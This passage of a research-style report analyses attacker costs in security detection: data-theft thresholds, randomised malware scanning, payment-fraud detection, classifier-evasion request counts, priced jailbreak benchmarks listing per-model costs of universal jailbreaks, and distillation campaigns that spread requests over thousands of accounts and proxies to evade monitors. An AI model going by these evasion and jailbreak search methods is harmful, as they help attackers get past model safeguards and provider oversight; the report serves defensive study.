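An insider who can stop normal uploads takes more than six times as much as one who can't. Durkota and colleagues suggest scheduling fake uploads on each computer, so that the defender would notice if they stopped.

All these figures come from solving the model. The researchers calculated both the thresholds and how much data the attacker could steal from the same upload records, so they didn't test whether the false positive rate would hold for new users. Thresholds and theft sizes were limited to values that were each four times the last, and a finer scale would change the figures. The attackers differ in what they know and can do, but all want to take as much data as possible, so the study doesn't test how the thresholds would perform against an attacker with a different goal.

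### Random malware tools

*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* estimates its payoffs from public data. The defender can run between one and four of 86 antivirus tools on each file, and chooses the set at random. The attacker knows the odds and picks a software vulnerability to exploit. In the notation used here, its payoff is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *c*.

Here *c* is the cost of the attack, and a flag brings no further penalty.

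The detection rates came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus tools. Its dataset had more than 30,000 malicious files, of which 3,515 were labelled with the vulnerability they exploited. Some vulnerabilities appeared in very few files, so the researchers adjusted their detection rates towards 50%. For example, a tool that caught the only file for a vulnerability received a rate of 60% instead of 100%. The false positive rates came from a separate set of benign files. About a quarter of the tools flagged more than 70% of the benign files they scanned.

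The US National Vulnerability Database scores each vulnerability's impact out of 10, and the study uses this score as both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss from a missed attack. The defender also loses twice the false positive rate, so a defender who flagged every benign file would lose only 2 points, a fifth of the loss from missing the most serious attack. The study solves for the best random choice and compares it with several simpler rules. The strongest of these was the best fixed set of tools, chosen with the attacker's response in mind.

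| Tools run on each file | Defender's loss, best fixed set | Defender's loss, best random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 2.27 |

Running one randomly chosen tool was better than always running the best four. The one-tool strategy picked ZoneAlarm with a probability of 62.5% and otherwise picked one of five other tools. Randomising cut the loss by 34% with one tool and by about 12% with four.

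The random choice was bound to do at least as well as a fixed set in this comparison, because a fixed set is a random choice that gives one set a probability of 100%, and the same model both selected the strategies and scored them. The table therefore shows how large the gain is in the model, but it is no evidence that the model is right. The random choice also won every time the researchers varied how heavily each side weighs its costs, but they solved the game again for each weighting, so the defender always knew the attacker's true payoff.

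The study also sets the attacker's costs incorrectly. It uses the database's exploitability score as the cost of an attack, assuming that a higher score means a harder attack, but in the scoring system a higher score means an easier one. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes the severity score as a combination of a vulnerability's impact and its degree of exploitability. The model therefore assigns the highest costs to the easiest attacks. This has no effect in the case where the attacker ignores costs, but it does affect the main results, so a company shouldn't copy the odds given there for each tool.

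The experiments also leave out deterrence. The researchers stopped raising the weight on the attacker's costs at the point where every attack would lose money, because the attacker would then stay away. The attacker also sends only one file, so the study doesn't test whether retrying would defeat the random choice.

### Fraud against a payment company

Tan, Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on real attacks in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. Several of them work for the Chinese payment company Ant Group. The fraudster they consider falsifies features of a transaction, such as the age of the account, to make it look honest. On the black market, a six-month-old account costs about $42, about $21 more than a new one.

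The defender responds by choosing at random which features to use. Suppose that falsifying a feature costs *C* and brings the fraudster an extra profit of *U* if the detector uses that feature. The defender uses it with probability

*C*/*U*,

or always, if *C* is at least as large as *U*. The fraudster then gains nothing on average by falsifying it. If an older account costs an extra $21 and would bring in an extra $50, the detector should consider account age 42% of the time. The detector thus relies most on features that are expensive to fake.

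The fraudster pays *C* whether or not the detector uses the feature, much as an attacker pays the request cost on every request. The formula has no separate detection cost, although the company closes the accounts it catches. The game is zero-sum, and the researchers solve it for each feature separately, which assumes that faking one feature doesn't affect the value of faking another.

Using fewer features makes a detector less accurate on honest data, so the full system, GAMER, combines two models. One uses every feature, and the other learns with features left out at random. If their outputs differ by an unusual amount, GAMER treats the transaction as possibly falsified and uses the second model's output. Otherwise it uses the first model's. It also keeps any fraud warning from the first model, since a fraudster would not falsify a transaction to make it look fraudulent.

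The thesis *Game Theoretic Optimization of Detecting Malicious Behavior* improved O2 Czech Republic's internal fraud detection system with a less invasive method that treats any existing yes-or-no classifier as a black box.

#### Simulated fraudsters

Tan and colleagues first simulated a fraudster who had a limited budget and knew what each feature cost to fake. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. One dataset, IEEE-CIS, had about 600,000 transactions with 173 features. At the fraudster's largest budget on that dataset, GAMER scored 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the best of four adversarially trained detectors and 0.42 for an ordinary detector.

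In that test, the defender knew the fraudster's exact costs. When the researchers instead gave it costs with errors of around 300% of the true values, the average F1 score fell by only 6.5%. This is reassuring for a defender who has to guess the costs, but it also suggests that much of the benefit comes from leaving out features at random, whatever the exact probabilities. A comparison with a detector that used each feature half the time also suggests this. The calculated probabilities raised the F1 score by up to 16% on IEEE-CIS, but by less than 2% on a dataset of European card payments. However, they reduced the fraudster's success rate by up to about a third on both datasets.

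The researchers also tried two standard attack programs, AutoAttack and Square Attack, which try to evade detection without considering the cost.

| F1 score on IEEE-CIS | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Best adversarially trained detector | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GAMER | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

GAMER was built for a profit-seeking fraudster, so its performance against these programs is evidence that it can handle other attackers. The size of its lead is less certain, because an attack on a randomised detector works best when it averages over many random draws, and a program that doesn't do this can make the detector look stronger than it is. Lucas and colleagues raised the same concern about other randomised defences.

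#### Real fraudsters

For the test on real transactions, the researchers trained GAMER on data from October and November 2022 and tested it on data from 28 November to 28 January. In January, fraudsters who had found weaknesses in the company's existing detector launched a wave of attacks that doubled the company's loss rate for the month. Users' complaints determined which transactions counted as fraud.

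GAMER raised the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.67 with one type of model and from 0.55 to 0.68 with another. The best adversarially trained detector scored 0.58. GAMER's improvements are about 24%, but the paper's summary gives 67.5%. The larger figure comes from a day-by-day comparison, and a few days when the ordinary model did very badly can dominate an average of daily percentages.

These fraudsters chose their own methods, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' model of an attack. But they had adapted to the company's old detector, not to GAMER, and fraudsters who had time to study GAMER might do better against it. An ordinary detector probably shares many of the old one's weaknesses, which would put it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

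The F1 scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. About 200 to 300 of the company's 110,000 daily transactions led to complaints, or roughly 0.2%. One adversarially trained detector scored 0.52 although it could barely distinguish fraud from honest payments. Such a score would be very unlikely at the real fraud rate, so the test probably used a sample with a much higher share of fraud. The company can't use a score from such a sample to estimate how many honest customers GAMER would flag.

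The company's security experts estimated the costs. They divided 302 features into three classes and put the cost of faking a feature at $81, $72.25 or $42.25 for every $100 of profit, depending on its class. GAMER used the features with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65 respectively. These are the square roots of the costs as fractions of $100, because the researchers estimated the profit from each feature as √(100*C*). Averages of several experts' estimates would not usually have such round square roots, so the researchers may have chosen the probabilities first. If the experts gave their estimates after the January attacks, they may also have known which features the fraudsters had faked.

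Tan and colleagues also report that after the company deployed GAMER, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. In separate figures from the company, more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts for falsification after account prices rose. Both results fit the prediction that higher costs deter attackers, though attack numbers can also change for other reasons. Regulators' data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, so part of the company's gain came at its competitors' expense.

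### The attacker in each test

The studies differ most in how far the attacker in the test departed from the one the researchers had designed for.

| Problem | Attacker in the test | What differed from training |
|---|---|---|
| URL lookups | The same attack algorithm | Only the individual attacks |
| DNS | A new best response to each detector | Nothing about its payoff |
| Google Drive | A calculated best response to each set of thresholds | In some tests, its knowledge and its control over normal uploads |
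| Malware tools | A calculated best response to each choice of tools | Nothing |
| Fraud, simulated | Fraudsters with a budget, and programs that ignored cost | In some tests, its costs or its aim |
| Fraud, real | The fraudsters of January 2023 | Their methods, but they had adapted to another detector |

The malware study tested its defence only against the exact attacker it was built for. The URL and DNS studies used new attacks or searched again for the best one, but kept the same kind of attacker. The Google Drive and fraud studies changed the attacker itself. In the Google Drive study, the wrong thresholds let an insider take 66% more data, while in the fraud study, wrong costs reduced GAMER's F1 score by only 6.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an F1 score doesn't measure what the attacker earns.

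None of the four studies of data theft, malware and fraud charges the attacker both a request cost and a separate detection cost. They are evidence that a defender gains by anticipating the attacker's response, but they don't test how the two costs affect that response. Petrova and colleagues' method could test this with little change. Researchers could subtract *c* and *dp* from the attacker's payoff, search for the attacker's best action against the already trained network, and see how that action changes as they raise each cost.

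## Laboratory counts of requests and flags

A few experiments on evading image classifiers count flagged requests separately from total requests, which provides some of the numbers missing from the studies of trained detectors.

Most evasion experiments don't limit the attacker's requests. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces this to an influential argument that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power. That is reasonable for work the attacker does on its own machine, out of the defender's view and control. But the defender can see and charge for every request, because requests pass through its service.

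### Requests and flags per evasion

In the main experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, the attacker has an image that a classifier recognises and wants a slightly altered version that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker submits altered images and sees only the classifier's decision on each. The classifier sorts ordinary photographs, so the researchers counted each correct answer as a flag. They measured the size of an alteration by either the total change across the image or the largest change to any one value in it. The table shows the median number of requests that existing methods needed to reach an alteration of a set size.

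| Method | Measure of size | Total requests | Flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Total change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Total change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Total change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Total change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The detector flagged at least half of the requests in every case. At the invented prices used earlier, a tenth of a cent per request and $5 per flag, the 1,752 requests in the fourth row cost $1.75 and the 953 flags cost $4,765. Earlier research tried to reduce the cost of requests, which is the smaller of the two.

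Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned some of these methods and cut the number of flags by 1.5 to 7.3 times, usually by sending more unflagged requests. These extra requests affect the attacker's bill in the same way as cover requests. They give the attacker information about the detector that would otherwise have to come from flagged requests, but they don't hide anything.

### When fewer flags are worth the extra requests

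A method that exchanges flags for requests saves money if the flags it avoids cost more than the requests it adds. The two are equal when

*d*/*c* = (requests added) / (flags avoided).

For total change, the redesigned method with the fewest flags was a version of HopSkipJump. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it cut flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged requests. The original sent 953 flagged and 799 unflagged requests. At the low end of both ranges, the new version sends about 635 flagged and 280,000 unflagged requests. It adds about 278,500 requests to avoid 318 flags, so the attacker breaks even when a flag costs roughly 900 times as much as a request.

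This is close to the researchers' estimate of about 1,000, but it combines a figure from one end of each range. Their detailed results for this method on the photographs show a 1.56-fold cut in flags and a 1,419-fold rise in unflagged requests, which put the break-even ratio at about 3,300. Even at a ratio of 10,000, the new version lowers the attacker's total cost by only 24%. The reduction would be 36% if requests were free.

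In the earlier cover-request formula, an attacker could respond to a higher penalty by sending more cover requests, which kept its expected penalty the same. With the methods tested here, the attacker can't get below about 611 flags. At that number, doubling *d* doubles its total penalty for flags.

Redesigning OPT produced the largest reduction in flags, a factor of 7.3, which looks impressive because the original drew so many. The new version still draws 686 flags and needs about 1.7 million requests. It costs an attacker less than the original OPT if a flag costs more than about 390 times as much as a request. But an attacker would compare it with the best method already available, the original HopSkipJump, and it costs less than that only if the ratio is above about 6,300.

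The attacker does much better with RayS. One redesigned version makes fewer requests of both kinds than the original, so it costs less at any prices. Another draws even fewer flags but sends more requests in total. The next table gives the attacker's total cost, calculated from the reported counts, in multiples of the cost of one request.

| *d*/*c* | Original: 328 requests, 244 flags | Fewer of both: 215 requests, 138 flags | Fewest flags: 390 requests, 103 flags |
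|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 215 | 390 |
| 1 | 572 | 353 | 493 |
| 10 | 2,768 | 1,595 | 1,420 |
| 100 | 24,728 | 14,015 | 10,690 |

The version with the fewest flags becomes the cheapest when *d*/*c* exceeds 5. At a ratio of 100, a defender who tested only the original method would overestimate the cost of evasion by more than a factor of two.

The researchers also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original version needed 225 requests, of which the detector flagged 172. The redesigned version needed 311 requests, of which 79 were flagged, so it costs less overall if the price of a flag is more than about 0.92 times the price of a request. The provider charged the same for every request and expected to receive such images, so there was no penalty for flags. At the prices above, the redesign would cut the bill from $860 to $395.

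These counts are medians, which suit a comparison of methods but may understate an attacker's average cost if a few images need far more requests than the rest.

### How large the ratio might be

Debenedetti and colleagues compared how many posts social networks allow with how many violations they tolerate, and concluded that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a request. An example in *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) uses similar rules but implies a much lower ratio. In the example, the attacker has to replace an account after 2,400 posts or ten violations. A million unflagged requests then use up about 400 accounts, while 100 flags use up ten. One flag therefore costs as much as 240 requests, which is too little to justify the redesigned HopSkipJump.

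The estimates differ mainly because they give the attacker different amounts of time. Each account is limited to 2,400 posts a day. Debenedetti and colleagues let the attacker reuse the same account over a few days, while Salmani and colleagues assume that it opens a new account whenever it reaches the limit. An attacker in a hurry therefore faces a lower ratio than a patient one. The service can also lower the ratio by allowing fewer posts a day, which makes each request more expensive. With a limit of 240 posts, the ratio in the example would fall to 24, though some honest users would reach the limit too.

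Both estimates also assume that the service judges each request separately. Sending more than a million requests to disguise one image would stand out on most services. Eykholt and colleagues argue that such probing is so unlike normal use that simple monitoring could stop many attacks before they succeed. If a detector also looked at patterns across requests, the attacker would be penalized for some requests that these experiments count as unflagged.

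### Methods that adjust to the prices

The standard methods treat a flag as no more expensive than any other request, and the redesigned ones treat unflagged requests as free. Salmani and colleagues developed a framework that takes the price ratio as an input and adjusts the attack to it. They set the cost of an unflagged request to 1 and the cost of a flagged one to *c*\*, so in the notation used here

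*d*/*c* = *c*\* − 1.

They applied the framework to four existing methods and gave the original and adjusted versions the same total budget. The table shows how much the adjusted versions reduced the median alteration on one of the tested networks.

| *d*/*c* | Budget, in request costs | Reduction in the size of the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | −5% to 16% |
| 4 | 15,000 | 6% to 32% |
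| 99 | 150,000 | 27% to 54% |
| 999 | 250,000 | 38% to 57% |

At a ratio of 1, adjusting to the prices made little difference, and one method did slightly worse. At ratios of 99 and above, adjusting improved all four methods substantially.

These percentages measure how much smaller the alteration to the image is for the same budget, not how much money the attacker saves. A 40% smaller alteration is less noticeable, but an attacker who was satisfied with the larger one may save more or less than 40%. Cost was measured for one component of the attack, the search for the point where the classifier's decision changes. When a flagged request cost 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the standard search cost about 2.5 times as much as the adjusted one. In theory, this advantage grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two prices, so each tenfold rise in the price of a flag adds only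 a modest amount to it.

The adjusted methods also beat the redesigned HopSkipJump when a flagged request cost 10,000 or 100,000 times as much as an unflagged one, and when only flags counted. The break-even ratios of 900 and 3,300 therefore apply to the 2023 methods. By 2025, some methods could exploit a ratio of 100, so a defender shouldn't assume that an attacker facing that ratio will ignore the cost of flags.

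### Counting calls to language models

Researchers have begun to count attackers' requests in a similar way for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a language model's safeguards. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published methods, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. The ranking depended on that number. Against one small model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests within five calls, and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

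A success rate at a fixed budget can still favour the more expensive method. *TRACE* (2026) defines the expected cost of a success as

average spending per target / success rate.

With a limit of 100 calls, Best-of-N used an average of 27.4 calls per harmful request and TAP used 16.2. TAP succeeded slightly less often but still needed fewer calls per success, about 17.7 compared with 28.5 for Best-of-N.

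He and colleagues chose to count calls partly because repeated attempts can lead to warnings and suspensions, but they didn't record which calls would lead to either. Of the 28.5 calls per success, 27.5 failed. A success would cost the attacker 28.5*c* if the service flagged none of the calls, and 28.5*c* + 27.5*d* if it flagged every failure. The published counts don't show where in this range the cost falls, because a model may refuse a request without the service taking any action against the account.

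*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures attacks by the computation they use, and reports that breaching a model took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others. Computation matters to an attacker who runs most of the attack on its own hardware, but it is a poor measure of exposure to a detector, because two attacks can use the same amount of computation while one sends the target far more requests.

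### A price in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, state the security of AI models as the amount an attacker should expect to spend. The leaderboard comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, and it looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of these domains. The estimated cost is approximately

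price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

The calculation assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on about a hundred requests each and stops at the first that passes. A correction raises the cost if many of the successful candidates are near-copies, because a random search is then less likely to find one. The results are from July 2026.

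| Model | Domains with a universal jailbreak | Expected cost of the first one, by domain | Average cost per one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 4 of 5 | $102 to $206 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 5 | $307 to $581 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 5 | over $14,200 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | over $14,200 | none found |

The last column divides the researchers' total spending on a model by the number of jailbreaks they found. This average and the expected cost of a first success can give different results for where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the expected cost of a first success, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. The expected cost is more relevant because an attacker usually needs only one success.

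Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their search method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This lower limit is the same for both models and every domain, so it can't show which model is more secure. The researchers did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they expect to work better against well-defended models.

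The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker searches. Without the initial test on eight requests, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting tested. The amounts exclude the cost of developing FAR.AI's tools, which the attacker is assumed to have already.

The formula includes the attacker's cost of using the model but has no term for flags, suspensions or replacement accounts. In this report's notation, this means keeping *c* and setting *d* to zero.

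Even a small risk of a penalty would raise the totals. The random search against Grok cost about $3,650 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each), and its first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so an attempt cost no more than about 9 cents on average. At that price, the lowest expected cost, $102, covers at least 1,100 attempts. If 1% of them led to a $20 penalty, the attacker would pay about $220 more, and the total would more than triple.

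Detection could also change the models' ranking by cost of attack. In a separate test without jailbreaks, the companies' services blocked 39% of chemical requests to Grok before the model answered, but at most 3% of those to Gemini. If disguised requests were blocked at the same rates, a penalty of less than a dollar per block would be enough to make Grok more expensive to attack than Gemini in that domain. This is only an illustration, because disguised requests are probably blocked less often. Adding block rates for the attacks themselves to the leaderboard could settle the question.

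The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft rating system for jailbreaks in late 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, the system scores what a jailbreak enables, how widely it applies, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use. None of the four scores measures the attacker's risk of being caught.

### Testing a detector across a range of prices

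A detector's designer rarely knows what a request or a flag costs an attacker, and these costs vary between attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of requests and the number of flags, so that anyone can calculate the total cost at their own prices. The designer can run every available evasion method against the detector, record its total and flagged requests, and find the cheapest method at each value of *d*/*c*. A range from 1 to 10,000 would cover the estimates above.

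This can change which detector is the better choice. Suppose the cheapest way to evade detector A takes 200 requests and brings 100 flags, while for detector B it takes 2,000 requests and brings 40 flags. (These counts are invented, and both detectors have the same false positive rate.)

| *d*/*c* | Cost of evading A, in request costs | Cost of evading B, in request costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,040 |
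| 10 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,200 | 42,000 |

A service should choose A if it can punish flags severely, and B if its users can replace a banned account for almost nothing. A test would always favour B if it counted only total requests, and A if it counted only flags.

The ratio determines which method is cheapest, but whether the attacker attacks at all also depends on the gain. Evading the commercial image detector would cost about $395 at the prices used earlier. That would deter someone who expected to earn $10 from a single upload, but not someone who could post the altered image a thousand times before the service recognised it. The designer therefore also needs to measure how long an evasion keeps working.

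## Evidence from services in use

An attacker's total detection cost depends on both the number of flags and the cost per flag, *d*. Most services punish an attacker by closing its account, so *d* is mainly the cost of a replacement account, plus any unused credit and lost time.

### What a replacement account costs

Most platforms ask a new user to confirm a phone number with a code sent by text message. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell these confirmations openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index of their daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers collected a year of prices from four vendors, and The Jerusalem Post reports that a throwaway number typically cost less than 30 cents. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives these averages:

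| Platform | Average price of one phone confirmation |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Facebook | $0.08 |

Prices also depend on the country of the phone number. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers built the index, says US and UK numbers are almost as cheap as Russian ones. Numbers in Japan and Australia are expensive because of SIM costs and photo-ID rules. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* lists prices of about $5 for Japan and $3 for Australia.

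Penalties this small hardly deter anyone. The attacker in the earlier examples gains $10 from an undetected request and pays $1 to send it. If each flag costs the attacker 10 cents, the deterrence threshold is 9/10.10, so the service would have to catch 89% of malicious requests to deter the attacker. With a $5 penalty it would have to catch 60%, compared with 30% at the $20 penalty used earlier.

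A phone confirmation is only part of the cost of a working account, which may also need a payment card or a history of normal use. The fraudsters Tan and colleagues studied paid about $42 for a six-month-old payment account. The index therefore gives a lower limit for *d*, which could be much higher on services that check more than a phone number.

The value of *d* also depends on how many flags an account survives. In the earlier social-network example, an account could commit ten violations before the attacker had to replace it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is stricter. Under the rules in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts once it is confident that they belong to a copying campaign. It can also ask users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country,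 and it bans those who fail. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, users in China often report suspensions without warning, and replacement accounts are sold on Taobao and Telegram.

### Campaigns to copy an AI model

Copying an AI model through its public interface takes many requests, which makes it a good test of games where the attacker pays per request and per detection. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distil Claude and does not sell access to it in China.

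Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). In September it described further campaigns. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, sent more than 151 million requests between May and July. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

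| Company accused | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

The Moonshot figures are for a relay. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

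In the February cases, Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and sometimes through information from other companies. Many of the prompts looked harmless on their own and became suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent variations of them tens of thousands of times.

Bans did little lasting harm to the campaigns. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a separate case in May, the operator of a banned research platform regained access within days.

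In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of copying US models since at least late 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies gave the scale only as billions of tokens across millions of requests, as quoted in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

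None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory by calling the accusation baseless and distillation a common, neutral technique. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, since US developers have distilled Chinese models. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the claims smears. US companies also train on each other's outputs. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

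Another objection is that an account on a proxy network may have nothing to do with copying. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* argues that both Anthropic and US officials misread the proxy services that resell access to Claude. Many ordinary developers in China use these services.

The request and account counts come from Anthropic alone, which competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns to support US limits on chip exports to China. The counts also cover only the campaigns Anthropic noticed, but they are still the best public evidence of how attackers spread their requests, whichever company was behind each campaign.

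### Why attackers split their requests

A detector that evaluates each account separately catches heavy users most easily. An attacker can lower the detection probability *p* by spreading its requests over more accounts, but it has to buy those accounts.

Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 requests a day for 30 days. An account that sends 1,000 requests a day has a 10% chance of being banned each day, and this chance grows with the square of its daily requests. The attacker replaces each banned account. These numbers are illustrative.

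| Accounts in use | Chance of a flag per request | Bans in the month | Accounts bought in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 600 | 650 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 400 |
| 173 | 1 in 17,300 | 173 | 346 |
| 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 75 | 475 |

Doubling the number of accounts halves *p* and the number of bans. In the cheapest plan, the attacker starts with 173 accounts and spends as much on replacements as on those first accounts. If detection carries no other penalty, the attacker's detection cost *d* is the price of one account. At $1 an account, the attacker pays $346 for accounts, or about a hundredth of a cent per request.

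The attacker's best number of accounts doesn't depend on the price of an account, because a higher price raises the cost of splitting and the cost of bans in the same proportion. Making accounts harder to obtain therefore costs the attacker more without encouraging it to hide better.

Proxy networks also give an attacker cover requests that other people pay for. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Because those customers pay for their own requests, only the number of customers limits how much cover the attacker can use.

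### Comparing a window of requests with benign traffic

A detector can look for attempts to copy a model across a large group of requests instead of in one account. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that checks whether a window of 1,500 requests, from one user or many, looks like ordinary traffic when taken together.

The detector first converts each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then compares the window with a sample of past benign requests by calculating

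similarity within the window + similarity within the benign sample − 2 × similarity between the two,

where each term is an average over pairs of requests. The result is close to zero if both groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions. It rises if the window concentrates on something unusual, even when every request in it looks normal. To set the threshold, the researchers compared benign samples with each other and took the value that 95% of those comparisons stayed below. The defender therefore needs no examples of attacks.

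Across 14 combinations of attack and benign traffic, the detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows and every window that contained only attack requests. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the requests came from the attacker, and 59% of those in which 5% did. One rival method caught 70.5% of windows at the 5% level, but it flagged 14.2% of benign windows. A service with a million benign requests a day would have about 670 windows daily and, at the 0.3% rate, about two false alarms.

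Large windows are essential for detection. In a test on five of the combinations, where the attacker sent a twentieth of the requests, the detection rate was 74.4% for windows of 1,500 requests and 1.2% for windows of 100. But an alarm about a large mixed window doesn't identify the attacker's accounts, so the service still has to find them before it can ban them.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose requests that resembled benign traffic. In the better of two attempts, detection at a twentieth fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. At a tenth or more, the detector still caught every window. These attackers were fairly simple, and the researchers expect stronger ones to do better.

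The detector also depends on clean reference data. When attack requests made up 1% of the supposedly benign sample, detection at a twentieth fell by about half, to 31%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 63% of truly benign windows.

The 0.3% false positive rate may not hold on a live service, because the researchers drew the reference and test windows from the same benign collections. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on successive weeks of real chat traffic. The threshold was meant to give a 1% false positive rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%.

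### What a monitor can learn from requests alone

Khilar, an independent researcher, asked what remains possible when a provider has failed to link an attacker's accounts through payments, network addresses or devices. The provider sees every request but doesn't know which accounts work together, and each of the attacker's accounts sends no more requests than a typical user.

Some honest users also act alike. Students ask about the same homework, and a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector can therefore spot a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of honest users in the same week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

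If a benign group sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign does, no test of the requests can tell them apart. The detection rate can then be at most

(allowed false alarm rate) / (share of weeks in which such a benign group appears).

For example, if such a group appears in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks.

If there is a lasting difference, the provider can find the campaign by waiting. The best test needs about

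ln(1/*α*) / *D*

weeks on average, where *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm and *D* measures how much a week with the campaign differs from one without it. At *α* = 1%, that is about five weeks if *D* is 1 and 46 weeks if *D* is 0.1. This assumes that successive weeks are independent.

A third result limits how much a careful attacker can take. Suppose a share *u* of ordinary requests would be useful for copying. Over *n* requests, the attacker can add only about

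√(2*u*(1 − *u*) *n* ln(1/*α*))

useful ones to the *un* that honest users would send anyway. In Khilar's data *u* was 1.48%, so an attacker sending 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could add about 51 useful requests to the usual 291. Sending four times as many requests would only double the 51. This limit applies when the monitor knows which accounts to watch. An attacker can do better if it doesn't.

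#### Tests on real conversations

Khilar developed several detectors on about a million real messages to ChatGPT and then tested them once on 17 later weeks. Fifty simulated attacker accounts replaced honest ones. The detectors looked for groups of accounts whose subjects differed from normal traffic in the same way.

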